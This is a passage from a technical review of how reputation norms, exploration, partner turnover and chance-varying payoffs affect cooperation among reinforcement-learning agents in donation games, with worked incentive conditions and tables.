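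The formula also shows why better credit assignment might not lead a defecting population to cooperate. If no partner gives more to agents with good reputations, the extra help per unit of reputation is zero, which makes the whole product zero. Agents using the method would then correctly learn not to donate, perhaps faster than with Q-learning. Better credit assignment helps an agent find its best response to the others, but cooperation becomes the best response only after several agents have changed their behavior.

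### Reputation inside the reward or the exploration rate

Some models make cooperation easier to reach by building reputation into the learning rule. They often place agents on a lattice, a grid on which each agent plays only with its neighbours. In these models, reputation affects the learner even if no partner responds to it, so cooperation isn't evidence that reputation alone is enough to move learners away from defection.

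LR2, a method from *Bottom-up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2025), puts reputation into the reward. An agent's reputation P is a running average of its neighbours' ratings. As Lin and colleagues describe it, the published formula is

reward = κr + (1 − κ)Pr,

where r is the payoff from the game and κ is a weight between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, a payoff of 4 counts as 4 for an agent with P = 1 but only 2 for an agent with P = 0. A bad reputation halves the reward even though the neighbours have treated both agents identically.

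By default, the published code uses a more direct bonus, adding 4P to the payoff. Each new rating has a weight of one half in the running average P. If neighbours rate cooperation 1 and defection 0, cooperating therefore earns an immediate bonus 2 higher than defecting does. This exceeds a cost of 1, so even an agent with γ = 0 has a reason to cooperate.

Lin and colleagues object that the method assumes a good reputation is beneficial, which is what it is meant to show. But the bonus doesn't guarantee cooperation. In their own experiment with one learner and two fixed partners, LR2 also learned to donate almost nothing.

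A model can instead make the exploration rate depend on reputation, for example by making agents with bad labels explore more. This changes behaviour directly, without changing the payoffs. An agent that prefers to defect helps 5% of the time at ε = 0.1 and 25% of the time at ε = 0.5, so measured cooperation rises even if the agent has learned nothing about reputation. Making agents with good labels explore less can also preserve cooperation artificially, through the low-exploration effect that Geng and colleagues found without reputations.

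The lattice also helps agents reach cooperation, because neighbours meet repeatedly, which allows direct reciprocity. Agents with few neighbours collect fewer samples between updates, which makes their learning noisier. Geng and colleagues studied a model with learning and a changing game but no reputations. They placed 105 agents in overlapping groups of three and varied how many groups each agent belonged to. They found that populations reached cooperation sooner when agents belonged to fewer groups, which fits their explanation that smaller batches speed up the escape from defection.

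## Which policies the theory allows and which ones learners find

Escaping from defection is useful only if there is a cooperative policy that learners will then keep. Evolutionary theorists usually check this by comparing a strategy with rare rivals from a fixed list. A learner isn't limited to such a list and can change how it treats bad partners without changing how it treats good ones, so it may find a profitable change that the theorists left out. The work discussed here combines reputation and changing partners with either evolution or learning, and keeps payoffs fixed.

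### What a fixed list leaves out

An agent that looks only at its partner's label has four possible policies. *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay, 2024) describes the standard model as a mixture of three strategies, which are unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and discriminators. This leaves out the mirror discriminator, which helps bad partners and refuses good ones. An agent that also looks at its own label has 16 possible policies.

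García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, show that such omissions can change a model's results. One of their examples is the repeated prisoner's dilemma with unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection and Tit-for-Tat, which copies the partner's last move. Two of the three strategies cooperate with each other, so the list favours cooperation. Adding every other strategy that responds to the partner's last move somewhat lowers the predicted level of cooperation.

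Another example is a public goods game that agents can sit out. Cooperation does well when only cooperators can punish and only defectors can be punished, which gives four strategies. It survives with nine strategies, when agents who sit out can neither punish nor be punished, but collapses with 24, when anyone can punish anyone.

García and Traulsen recommend including every strategy of the same complexity. They see reinforcement learning as one way to do this, because a learner builds its policy from observations and actions instead of choosing from a list. But the designer still decides what the agents observe and which actions they may take, and either choice can exclude policies, as a short list does.

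With a complete list of policies, the evolutionary test and the learner's test are nearly the same. If an agent's partners have fixed policies, and no change at a single observation would raise the agent's long-run reward, then no combination of changes would either. So it is enough to check four observations instead of comparing the discriminator with 15 rivals. Murase and Hilbe do this by working out the best action for each combination of the two agents' labels. The shortcut requires that the agent can take either action at every observation, and that the observation includes everything about the agent's situation that affects its later rewards. Some of the best-known models do not meet one of these requirements.

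### Image scoring when agents may help bad partners

In the image-scoring model of Geng and colleagues, agents have to refuse partners they see as bad. The team does not work out the case without this restriction, so the calculation that follows extends their model and is not one of their results.

Suppose everyone is good and discriminates, exploration is negligible, and an agent meets a partner with a visible bad label. Helping costs c. Under image scoring it also earns a good label, exactly as helping a good partner would, and the next partner sees that label with probability q. Refusing saves c but earns a bad label. The net gain from helping the bad partner is therefore

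γqb − c,

which is the same as the gain from helping a good one. With b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, it is 1.25 in both cases. At γ = 0.999, the value in Geng and colleagues' simulations, it is about 3.5.

For the discriminator to be a strict best response, this gain would have to be positive for good partners and negative for bad ones. That is impossible, because the agent should help everyone if γqb is above c and no one if it is below c. By the partial converse of the stability theorem, learners cannot settle on a policy that prescribes a strictly worse action at some observation, so the discriminator policy is not a resting point once refusing bad partners is optional.

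Helping everyone is not stable either. Suppose a share d of the population discriminates and the rest help everyone. A good label is worth γqbd, so helping is worthwhile only if d is above c/(γqb), or about 22% at γ = 0.999. Above that share, learners have an incentive to help bad partners too, which reduces the number of discriminators, while below it they have an incentive to refuse everyone.

This leaves general defection as the only outcome that passes the test in a large population. A good label is worth the same no matter which partner the agent earned it by helping, so a strict best response must treat all partners alike. But if every agent does this, a good label brings no extra help, and refusing saves c. Chiva Gil's 500 learners, who saw both labels and could help anyone, collapsed into defection under image scoring.

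Biologists had found the same weakness in evolutionary models. Leimar and Hammerstein argued in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (2001) that an agent pursuing its own payoff should care about its own score and not its partner's. Panchanathan and Boyd showed in *A tale of two defectors* (2003) that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once agents make errors. Errors give some agents bad labels, and discriminators lose their own good labels by refusing to help them. They found that cooperation is stable if agents use a standing strategy instead, although this requires more information than the partner's past actions.

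Murase and Hilbe derive conditions that contain the same conflict. Under image scoring, helping good partners is best only if b/c is above 1, and refusing bad partners is best only if b/c is below 1.

Other norms avoid this conflict because they judge help for a bad partner differently. The next table shows the net gain from helping in a population of good discriminators, again with b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.9 and γ = 0.5:

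| Norm | Helping a good partner | Helping a bad partner |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | γqb − c = 1.25 | γqb − c = 1.25 |
| Simple standing | γqb − c = 1.25 | −c = −1 |
| Shunning | γqb − c = 1.25 | −c = −1 |
| Stern judging | γqb − c = 1.25 | −γqb − c = −3.25 |

Stern judging gives agents the clearest incentive to refuse bad partners. An agent that helps a bad partner loses c and the good label it would have earned by refusing. The discriminator is then a strict best response whenever γqb is above c, so the designer doesn't have to forbid anything. Simple standing and shunning also make refusal the better choice, because the agent gets the same label either way and keeps c. Shunning still fails, because it leaves very few agents with good labels.

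A norm can also work if it excuses refusals only some of the time. Suppose helping always earns a good label, and refusing a bad partner earns one with probability p. The gain from helping a bad partner is γqb(1 − p) − c. With b/c = 5, patient learners who see every label do better by refusing if p is above 0.8. Murase and Hilbe's condition for norms with random verdicts gives the same figure. With γ = 0.5 and q = 0.9, p only has to exceed 0.56. Less patient learners place less value on their labels, so a smaller chance of a good label is enough for them to refuse a bad partner.

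### When agents cannot see their own label

A discriminator's choices depend only on its partner's label, but a learner may need to see its own label to discover that discriminating increases its payoff. Evolutionary models avoid this problem because they compare the total payoffs of complete strategies. Those totals include any help a discriminator receives later, whether or not it could trace that help to its own actions.

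One-step Q-learning credits an action through the value of the next observation. In Geng and colleagues' solution for image scoring, a good label is worth qb more than a bad one to an agent that makes the same choice, or 4.5 when b = 5 and q = 0.9. An action that earns a good label leads to the more valuable observation, and the update credits the action with this difference multiplied by γ.

If the agent sees only its partner's label, the two cases share one entry in its table and the difference between them disappears. For fixed policies, refusing then earns c more than cooperating under any norm.

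The simplest way to restore the missing link is to show agents their own label. Agents could also work out their label from memory. Under image scoring they need to remember only their last action, and under stern judging they also need their last partner's label. Alternatively, the algorithm could add up the actual rewards from two encounters before using an estimate from the table, so that the reward a good label brings in the second encounter counts toward the first action. With visible labels, little exploration and discriminating partners, helping a good partner would again gain γb − c.

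It is unclear whether this problem affected the 2021 experiment. Anastassacos and colleagues define 16 action rules that depend on both agents' labels, but they write in describing the Q-learning algorithm that "states correspond to opponents' reputations". The rules they name when reporting results are unconditional defection, the discriminator, its mirror and unconditional cooperation, which are the only four that ignore an agent's own label. These results are consistent with agents that saw only their partner's label, since such agents could learn no other rules, but agents that saw both labels could have learned these four too.

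The seeding experiment doesn't settle the matter. With two fixed discriminators among ten agents, the others learned to discriminate. If they saw their own labels, this is easy to explain, because the fixed agents made a good label valuable. If they didn't, refusing should still have earned c more than helping. But that result assumes fixed policies, and these agents kept changing theirs. A learner updates its estimate for helping mostly while it prefers to help, when it usually has a good label. It updates its estimate for refusing mostly while it prefers to refuse, when it tends to receive less help. The two estimates could then reflect the payoffs of whole policies rather than single actions, which would favour helping.

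The 2021 result counts more strongly against the optimistic view if the agents could see their own labels, because they then had both the incentive and the information to cooperate and still failed to. If they couldn't, widespread defection is roughly what their learning rule should produce, and we can infer little from it about agents that can see their labels.

### Mirror policies

Stern judging supports both discriminators and mirror discriminators, because swapping the two labels leaves the norm unchanged. In a population of mirror discriminators, everyone is bad. If labels are always visible, an agent that helps a bad partner gains γb − c, because it keeps the bad label that brings it help. An agent that helps a good partner loses γb + c. The mirror policy is therefore a strict best response when γ > c/b, as is the discriminator policy.

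A list of only three strategies leaves out this second solution. Santos, Pacheco and Santos (2016), in *Evolution of cooperation under indirect reciprocity and arbitrary exploration rates*, include all four ways of mapping the partner's label to an action. They find that under stern judging, populations that learn by imitation move toward whichever of the two conditional strategies is in the majority. They conclude that the meanings of "good" and "bad" depend on how agents act, and that separate populations could settle on opposite conventions.

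For learners, a mixture can be worse than either convention. Let s be the share of discriminators among an agent's partners, and suppose the rest are mirror discriminators. Having a good label instead of a bad one then changes the expected value of the next encounter by γb(2s − 1). This gives three cases under stern judging:

| Share of discriminators | Best response | With b/c = 5 and γ close to 1 |
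|---|---|---|
| above 1/2 + c/(2γb) | discriminate | above 60% |
| between the two limits | refuse everyone | 40–60% |
| below 1/2 − c/(2γb) | mirror | below 40% |

In the middle range, a label makes too little difference to outweigh the cost of helping. The range narrows to 45–55% at b/c = 10 and widens to 25–75% at b/c = 2. Anastassacos and colleagues report that the split among their introspective agents occasionally allowed unconditional defection. The calculation may explain this, although it covers agents that maximize only their own payoff.

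Missing information can break the symmetry between the two conventions. Geng and colleagues' agents treat a partner as good when they can't see its label, so discriminators help that partner and mirror discriminators refuse it. Under stern judging with q = 0.9 and no exploration, a population of discriminators can cooperate all the time. Mirror discriminators would cooperate only about 82% of the time, because they refuse partners whose bad labels they miss, and some of them earn good labels by refusing, which leads others to refuse them. The default makes the discriminator convention more profitable for the group, but a lone agent in a mirror population still gains nothing by switching.

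### Exploration as a permanent error

Agents with a fixed exploration rate never stop making random moves, and other agents cannot distinguish these from deliberate ones. Among discriminators with visible labels, a good partner receives help with probability 1 − ε/2 and a bad one with probability ε/2. Under stern judging, helping a good partner is therefore worthwhile if

γb(1 − ε) > c.

Exploration at rate ε weakens the incentive as much as mislabelling a share ε/2 of all actions does in Glynatsi and colleagues' formula. This makes little difference at ε = 0.1 and b/c = 5.

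Random moves can have a much larger effect on the labels themselves. Suppose every agent prefers the discriminator policy, sees all labels and makes no errors apart from exploration. Balancing the good labels that agents gain against those they lose gives the long-run cooperation rate under each norm:

| Norm | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| Simple standing | 99.0% | 90.7% |
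| Image scoring | 50% | 50% |
| Shunning | 0.5% | 5% |

Under image scoring, only a random act of help can stop the chain of refusals that follows a random refusal. Random help is as common as random refusal, so half of all actions end up cooperative, no matter how rare exploration is. Under shunning, an agent that randomly helps a bad partner still gets a bad label, so good labels almost disappear.

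Requiring agents to refuse bad partners changes these figures. In Geng and colleagues' image-scoring model, agents explore only with partners they treat as good, so a chain of refusals ends only when an agent misses a bad label and helps. With q = 0.9, a population of discriminators would cooperate in about 95% of encounters at ε = 0.01, but in only 66% at ε = 0.1. With q = 1, nothing would stop these chains, and cooperation would eventually disappear at any positive exploration rate. The 10% of labels that agents miss when q = 0.9 therefore help sustain cooperation in this model, even though they weaken the incentive to help.

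Long-run figures like these are meaningful only if the labels settle. Morsky and colleagues prove that they do for all four norms in the standard model with a fixed mix of the three usual strategies, whether reputations are public or private. In that model, an agent that intends to help may fail to, but a defector never helps by accident. Exploration can cause both errors, which matters for learning because accidental help gives defectors their only experience of what cooperation brings.

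Evolutionary studies usually define "exploration rate" differently from reinforcement learning. Santos, Pacheco and Santos use it for the probability that an agent adopts a random strategy when it would otherwise consider imitating someone. They simulated populations of 50 with b = 5 and c = 1, and modelled mistaken actions separately. High exploration rates increased cooperation under image scoring and simple standing, but reduced it slightly under stern judging and shunning. The random strategies moved populations out of general defection where that was a common outcome, but disrupted cooperation where populations already spent most of their time in a stable cooperative state. Stern judging still produced the most cooperation overall.

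This finding doesn't mean that Q-learners should explore more under simple standing. An agent in the evolutionary model keeps a random strategy until its next update, whereas an ε-greedy learner returns to its preferred policy after a single random move. Sampling noise is a closer equivalent to the random strategy because it can change which action the learner prefers.

### Cooperation without reciprocity

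A population can also cooperate for reasons unrelated to reputation. In the clearest case, Geng and colleagues found that, in the plain donation game, learners with outdated estimates keep returning to cooperation if ε is below 1 − √(c/b). This limit is 0.29 at b/c = 2 and 0.55 at b/c = 5, both above the common setting of ε = 0.1.

The learners never come to value cooperation more than defection. Their two estimates become equal, and they switch back and forth between the two actions. Geng and colleagues calculate the share of time for which cooperation ranks first:

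w = 1/2 + [1/(2(1 − ε))] × √[(b(1 − ε)² − c)/(b − c)].

With b = 5, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, w is 98.5%. Including random moves, the agents cooperate about 94% of the time, compared with 90.5% for discriminators under stern judging at the same exploration rate. A researcher who looked only at cooperation rates might conclude that reputation does harm.

The learners don't have to start out preferring cooperation. When exploration is rare, their initial estimate for cooperation only has to be above the long-run value of mutual defection, which is close to zero. A learner that begins by defecting lowers its estimate for defection until cooperation ranks first.

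The analysis covers two learners that start with identical estimates, learn slowly and update after every encounter. The effect may be weaker in a population, where agents would not all switch at the same time. Larger batches should also weaken it, since they give agents more chances to update the action they rarely choose. In a game with a single observation, an agent tries that action at least once in 96% of batches of 64 at ε = 0.1, but in only 27% at ε = 0.01, so large batches don't reliably prevent the effect. Experiments on reputation therefore need controls that separate this effect from reciprocity.

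The 2021 experiment used a norm that labels everyone bad, whatever they do, as a control. Comparing stern judging with this norm showed that stern judging added very little at b/c = 5. But when everyone is labelled bad, agents almost always face the same observation, so they collect more samples for each entry in their tables, which may itself affect how long outdated estimates last.

A closer comparison would randomly shuffle the existing labels among the agents before every encounter. This would preserve the current proportion of good labels, and agents would still meet partners with good and bad labels, but their actions would no longer affect how others treat them. Any cooperation that remained could not be due to reputation.

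Neither the limit on ε nor the formula for w contains γ, the discount factor on later rewards. Setting γ to 0 removes the incentive to earn a good label in the two-sided game but leaves the effect of outdated estimates. This control would not work for Smit and Santos's agents, which credit later help to an earlier action without a discount factor.

Under stern judging with b/c = 5 and patient learners, a good label is worth earning at any exploration rate ε below about 0.8, while the effect in the plain game ends at 0.55. At ε = 0.6, helping a good partner still gains about 1. Overall cooperation would be modest at this rate because so many moves are random, so the useful measure is which action ranks first in the agents' tables.

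Researchers could also freeze all agents' policies at the end of training while the agents keep updating their estimates. If reputation supports cooperation, the estimate for helping a good partner should stay above the estimate for refusing, by about 3.5 under stern judging with b = 5, c = 1, ε = 0.1 and γ close to 1. If cooperation depended on outdated estimates, refusing would end up ahead by c. This comparison works only if the agents see their own labels.

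None of these controls directly tests whether agents treat good and bad partners differently. Ordinary encounters may not show it either, because discriminators under stern judging rarely meet a bad partner. Researchers could give a few agents bad labels by hand and record whether their next partners refuse to donate to them. Discriminators would usually refuse, but the deep learners that donated the same amount to everyone in Lin and colleagues' experiments would not change their behaviour.

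## What changing partners do to the incentive and to learning

Reputation theory already assumes that agents meet partners at random, so changing partners doesn't by itself remove the incentive to help. The incentive disappears when too few partners act on reputation, and the number who do can change as agents learn.

### How many partners must act on reputation

Let m be the share of an agent's possible partners who are discriminators, and suppose the others ignore labels. Only discriminators reward a good label, so m scales down the benefit in the condition γqb > c that Geng and colleagues derived for a population of discriminators. Under stern judging, helping a good partner is now worthwhile if

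γqmb > c.

Unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors add nothing to m, because they treat an agent the same whatever its label. Mirror discriminators reduce m. In Smit and Santos's two-group model, m is only about 0.1 for a minority agent whose majority partners ignore labels.

The 2021 seeding experiment used γ = 0.99, q = 1 and b/c = 5, for which the formula requires m to exceed 0.202. In that experiment, two fixed discriminators in a population of ten were enough to bring about cooperation. Each learner had nine possible partners, so two discriminators gave it an m of 0.222, just above the threshold, while one would have given 0.111. This comparison is this report's own calculation, and Anastassacos and colleagues do not report it.

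The formula also suggests why the shift to cooperation was sudden. With two seeded agents, a learner gains only 0.1 more by helping a good partner than by refusing. Once one learner has joined the seeded agents, this advantage rises to 0.65 for the other learners, and it approaches 3.95 as m approaches 1.

The match isn't a strong test, because m can only change in steps of one ninth in a population of ten. Any threshold between 0.111 and 0.222 would fit equally well. That the same 20% share was enough in populations of other sizes is better evidence. In a population of 50, for example, ten seeded agents give an m of 0.204 and nine give 0.184. Varying the benefit would test the formula more directly. For ten agents with γ = 0.99 and q = 1, it predicts:

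| b/c | m must exceed | Seeded agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.505 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.337 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.202 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 1 |

The seeding experiment used only b/c = 5, so the other rows are untested.

The calculation assumes that learners can connect their actions to their own labels, which is doubtful if they see only their partner's label. It also assumes that the other learners ignore labels, although some may already discriminate and others may have adopted the mirror policy. Finally, it ignores the noise in the learners' estimates, which could easily hide a gain of 0.1.

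### What happens when the same agents rarely meet again

Random matching can even favour reputation over direct reciprocity. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, studied a population in which two randomly drawn agents play at a time while everyone else watches. Their conditions for full cooperation depend on how likely the same pair is to meet again. Under direct reciprocity, that chance must exceed c/b. Under indirect reciprocity in a population of n agents, where observers misread an action with probability μ, it must exceed

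c / [b + (n − 2)((1 − 2μ)b − c)].

In a population of 50 agents where cooperating takes c = 1 from an agent and gives its partner b = 5, and 1% of observations are wrong, direct reciprocity can sustain cooperation only if two agents have at least a 20% chance of meeting again. Indirect reciprocity needs a chance of only about 0.5%, because 48 other agents also respond to what an agent does. This advantage depends on accurate observation, and at an error rate of 40% both need a 20% chance.

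Pal and colleagues then let strategies spread by imitation and occasionally introduced random new ones. In populations limited to one kind of reciprocity, only indirect reciprocity led to cooperation when pairs met rarely, but direct reciprocity produced more cooperation than indirect reciprocity when pairs met often.

The study also included generalised reciprocity, in which an agent treats its next partner the way its last partner treated it. When agents could mix all three kinds of reciprocity and mostly imitated each other, generalised reciprocity often led the population to defect. An agent that responds to its own recent treatment instead of its partner's label lowers m in the condition above for everyone it meets. But this study combines reputation with changing partners and imitation, so it doesn't show what individual learners would do.

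For learners, the cleanest comparison of matching rules comes from Lin and colleagues. They trained one agent with two partners whose policies never changed, first letting pairs meet repeatedly within an episode and then allowing each agent to donate to each partner only once. The next table gives the payoffs of their method, the reciprocity gradient, as a share of the payoff from full cooperation:

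| Partners | What the agent learns | Pairs meet repeatedly | One donation per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that follow stern judging | how much to donate | 73% | 73% |
| Two that follow simple standing | how much to donate | 91% | 70% |
| One conditional cooperator, one defector | how much to donate and how to rate others | 98% | 80% |

Removing repeat encounters made no difference under stern judging, where the agent has to treat good and bad partners differently. The researchers estimate that an agent that never donated would earn 56%, so the trained agent's 73% under both matching rules is a modest success. Under simple standing, helping everyone was the best response, so the drop there wasn't a failure to discriminate. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to shorter episodes, which had six donations instead of about 18 and so provided less data for modelling the partners.

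In the third task, the loss came from the agent's ratings of others, which affect its payoff mainly by changing how a partner behaves later. Without repeat encounters, the learning signal for ratings was five times weaker.

Standard actor-critic methods had more trouble with the change. Against stern judging, their payoffs fell from 46–49% to at most 30%, which by the same estimate is worse than never donating. New partners may therefore make it harder for ordinary learners to discover an incentive, even when the incentive is intact. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a learning method called COOPER with randomly paired partners in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*. COOPER agents adapted to partners that followed existing reputation rules.

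A larger experiment shows that whole populations can learn to cooperate despite constant regrouping, though the reward helped them do so. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) trained 15 deep Q-learners, which use a neural network instead of a table. Each round, Wu split them at random into three groups of five, and each agent chose one action to play against everyone in its group. The payoffs were equivalent to b/c = 2. Agents cooperated in about 95% of rounds when the experiment included reputations, and consistently defected when it didn't.

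However, Wu adds each agent's reputation, a number between −1 and 1, directly to its reward. Among cooperators, an agent that always cooperates can get up to 2 more per round from reputation than one that always defects, while cooperating lowers its payoff by only 1. Cooperating could therefore bring more reward than defecting even if m were zero.

Agents could pass on their opinions of others, but spreading those opinions more widely had little effect on cooperation in this game. Wu suggests that regrouping already lets agents observe much of the population at first hand. An agent sees four of the 14 others each round, so after ten rounds it has about a 97% chance of having met any particular one. Frequent changes of partner can therefore make reputations better known, at least in a small population.

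### Agents who come and go

In most of these models partners change but the population doesn't. Suppose instead that an agent stays after each encounter with probability δ, and a newcomer replaces it if it leaves. A good label is worthless to an agent that has left, so the effective discount factor is γδ and the condition becomes

γδqmb > c.

If δ = 0.9, agents stay for ten encounters on average, and with γ = 0.99 the effective discount factor is 0.891. At b/c = 5 and q = 1, the required m rises from 0.202 to 0.224, so two seeded agents among nine partners would no longer be quite enough.

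Turnover can also lower m. If newcomers start by defecting and have to learn to discriminate, only agents that have stayed long enough to learn will respond to labels. At δ = 0.9, about 23% of the population has been present for at least 14 encounters and 21% for at least 15. Without seeded agents, newcomers would have to learn within 14 encounters to keep m above 0.224. With a learning rate of 0.01, 14 updates move an estimate only 13% of the way to a new value, so a population with this much turnover would need newcomers that are already trained.

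Clark and colleagues examine reputation in a large population with turnover. An agent's record is the number of times it has defected, and newcomers start at zero. Occasionally, an error turns a cooperative act into a recorded defection. Partners see only each other's records. They both cooperate if both records are below a threshold K, and otherwise both defect. The model includes changing partners but not learning or changing payoffs.

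Whether the rule works depends on the payoffs within an encounter. Rescale them so that mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. Let g be the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and l the loss from cooperating with a defector. When agents stay for a long time and errors are rare, the rule can sustain cooperation as a strict best response only if

g < l/(1 + l).

The donation game never meets this condition. Defecting saves c whatever the partner does, so g and l are both c/(b − c). With b = 5 and c = 1, both are 0.25, while l/(1 + l) is only 0.2.

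As with image scoring, the record gives an agent no reason to treat good and bad partners differently. That reason has to come from the payoffs of the encounter itself, so defecting must benefit the agent more against a defector (l) than against a cooperator (g). Clark and colleagues show that no other rule based on such records can make cooperation a strict best response when l is no greater than g.

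The exact condition comes from two limits on s, the share of agents with good records. One limit comes from agents one defection away from a bad record, which must still be willing to defect against a bad partner. If such an agent cooperates instead, it loses l but keeps its record, and it can then expect to meet s/(1 − s) good partners, each worth 1, before the next bad one. For defection to be the better choice, l must exceed s/(1 − s), so s must be below l/(1 + l).

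Newcomers set the other limit. Cooperation requires both partners to have good records, so a newcomer earns s per encounter at first, while the average agent earns s². Newcomers must defect against the share 1 − s of partners with bad records, and each defection must reduce their future earnings by more than g, or they would also defect against partners with good records. The total loss, (1 − s)g, can't exceed their initial advantage, s(1 − s), so g must be below s. Both limits can hold only if g is below l/(1 + l).

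Even when they do, at most 71% of agents can have good records in the long run with g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, so both agents cooperate in at most about half of all encounters.

Longer stays don't automatically help in this model. Records never improve, so with a fixed K almost every long-lived agent eventually gets a bad one, and the community has to raise K to compensate. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) makes different assumptions and also finds that the most cooperation a community can sustain doesn't rise steadily with players' expected lifespans. At intermediate lifespans, players can sustain some cooperation if g is above l but none if g is below l, so the payoff feature that helps in Clark and colleagues' model can hurt here. In the two-label model, staying longer reliably strengthens the incentive because each label lasts only until the agent's next action.

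Bad starting records can also lower a population's long-run share of good records, even when everyone keeps following the same rule. For δ = 0.8, an error rate of 2% and K = 2, Clark and colleagues calculate that a population starting with clean records settles at 98.6% good records, while one starting with only bad records settles at 64.7%. With K = 1, both settle at 24.8%.

### When partners are still learning

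So far m has been fixed or has depended only on turnover. When the partners are learners, m changes whenever one of them changes its policy. In a population of ten with b/c = 5 and no seeded agents, a discriminator has one fewer discriminating partner than a defector does, because it can't meet itself. Leaving exploration aside, their incentives are:

| Discriminators in the population | m for a discriminator | m for a defector | Which policy pays more |
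|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.111 | defecting, for everyone |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.222 | defecting for discriminators, discriminating for defectors |
| 3 | 0.222 | 0.333 | discriminating, for everyone |

With two discriminators, the outcome depends on who learns faster. If a defector switches first, there are three discriminators and everyone has an incentive to discriminate. If a discriminator switches first, only one remains and everyone has an incentive to defect. Seeded agents prevent the second outcome because they keep m from falling below 0.222 for any learner.

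A temporary dip in m can become permanent. A learner responds to an average of m over its recent experience rather than to its current value. With a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate mainly reflects the last ten or so updates, and with a rate of 0.01, the last hundred or so. If m stays below the threshold for longer than that, the learner starts to defect. This lowers m for the others, who may then defect as well. By the time the original cause has passed, there may be too few discriminators to restore the incentive.

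This is reasoning from the incentives, not an experimental result. It also suggests that an established cooperative population is fairly safe at b/c = 5, because most agents would have to stop responding to labels at about the same time. The risk is greatest early in training, when few agents respond to labels, and at low b/c, where the threshold is high.

The closest test involves direct reciprocity, without reputations. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulated 2,500 learners who each play a long repeated game with everyone in the population. An agent's strategy consists of its probability of cooperating after its partner has cooperated and its probability of cooperating after its partner has defected. The first minus the second measures the agent's reciprocity. After each round of games, every agent shifts its strategy in the direction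 that most increases its average payoff. Against a given partner, cooperating more raises an agent's payoff only if the partner's reciprocity exceeds c/b, so reciprocity plays the same role here as m does with reputations.

The simulations began with random strategies and c/b = 0.5. Agents quickly stopped cooperating with partners who had defected. When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, it ended in a strategy that almost always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. Cooperation recovered in the varied population because slow learners were still reciprocating strongly when the others had stopped forgiving, which kept cooperation profitable.

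Wolfe and Plotkin prove that cooperation can't recover from a disturbance when everyone learns at the same rate, which supports the argument that a dip can be permanent. They also find that cooperation can recover when rates vary, because slow learners can keep the dip from becoming permanent. But their agents calculate the best direction of change without sampling noise, and such noise can also help learners stop defecting.

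Geng and colleagues report a population that recovered from defection in a similar game. Their agents used actor-critic learning to choose among fixed strategies of the same two-number kind, starting with equal probabilities. The population moved first to unconditional defection, then to Tit-for-Tat, and then to a more forgiving version of it. It later cycled among several strategies while cooperation stayed close to 100%. The population may have recovered because each agent kept some probability on every strategy, so reciprocity never disappeared completely.

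The seeding experiment provides some indirect evidence that varied learning rates could help when agents use reputations. Two fixed discriminators, which are in effect learners with a learning rate of zero, were enough to prevent a collapse. Varying the learning rates of ordinary agents might also prevent one, without fixing any agent's behaviour. Researchers could test this by letting a population learn to cooperate, forcing some agents to ignore labels for a set number of encounters, and then letting them respond to labels again. If this reasoning is right, cooperation should return after short interruptions but not after long ones that push m below c/(γqb), and populations with varied learning rates should recover from longer interruptions.

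## Whether cooperation survives payoffs that vary by chance

A drought can make a favour less valuable even if everyone cooperates. In Jiang and colleagues' model, cooperation restores the resource, but here the agents can't influence the payoff state. They can only decide whether a good label is still worth cooperating for. None of the studies discussed so far combines learning, reputation and chance variation in one model, so the calculations below extend the fixed-payoff condition of Geng and colleagues, γqb > c. They aren't results from that study, and they still need to be tested in simulations.

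### The benefit at the next encounter

Suppose the payoff state s sets the current benefit and cost, and changes regardless of what anyone does. The norm is stern judging, nearly everyone is a discriminator with a good label, and exploration is negligible. As with fixed payoffs, an agent that refuses a good partner saves the cost now but risks losing help at its next encounter. The only change is that the benefit may be different by then, so helping a good partner pays if

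γq E[b′ | s] > c(s).

E[b′ | s] is the average benefit at the next encounter, given the current state, and c(s) is the current cost. The current benefit doesn't appear because it goes to the partner. Refusing a bad partner is still better in every state.

Suppose the benefit is 5 in a rich state and 2 in a poor one, with c = 1, γ = 0.9 and q = 0.5. If the benefit were always 2, a good label would be worth 0.45 × 2 = 0.9, which is less than c, so agents would refuse everyone. If the state is instead drawn independently each time with equal odds, the average benefit is 3.5 and a good label is worth 1.575, so agents do better by helping in both states. Only the average matters when draws are independent, so benefits of 7 and 0 would give the same result.

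Weather and markets usually change more slowly than this. Let p be the probability that the state stays the same until the next encounter. The average next benefit is then 5 − 3p in the poor state and 2 + 3p in the rich one, which gives these values for a good label:

| Probability that the state persists (p) | Label earned in the poor state | Label earned in the rich state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.18 | 0.97 |
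| 0.5 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 0.9 | 1.04 | 2.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 2.18 |

Helping lowers an agent's payoff by 1, so agents stop helping in the poor state once p exceeds 0.926, when poor spells last more than 13.5 encounters on average. More patient learners tolerate slightly longer poor spells. With γ = 0.95, a learner would still help in the poor state at p = 0.95. But even a very patient learner can't use the label it earns now to benefit from good times ten encounters away, because its next action will replace that label.

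When p is below 0.074, helping in the rich state is not worthwhile, because the poor state almost always follows immediately. If nobody helps in the rich state, a label earned in the poor state is useful only when the next encounter is also poor. That label is worth at most 0.45 × 0.074 × 2, or about 0.07, so cooperation disappears in the poor state too. When p is high, cooperation can fail in the poor state and continue in the rich one. At p = 0.95, a label earned in the rich state is worth 2.14 even if nobody helps in the poor state.

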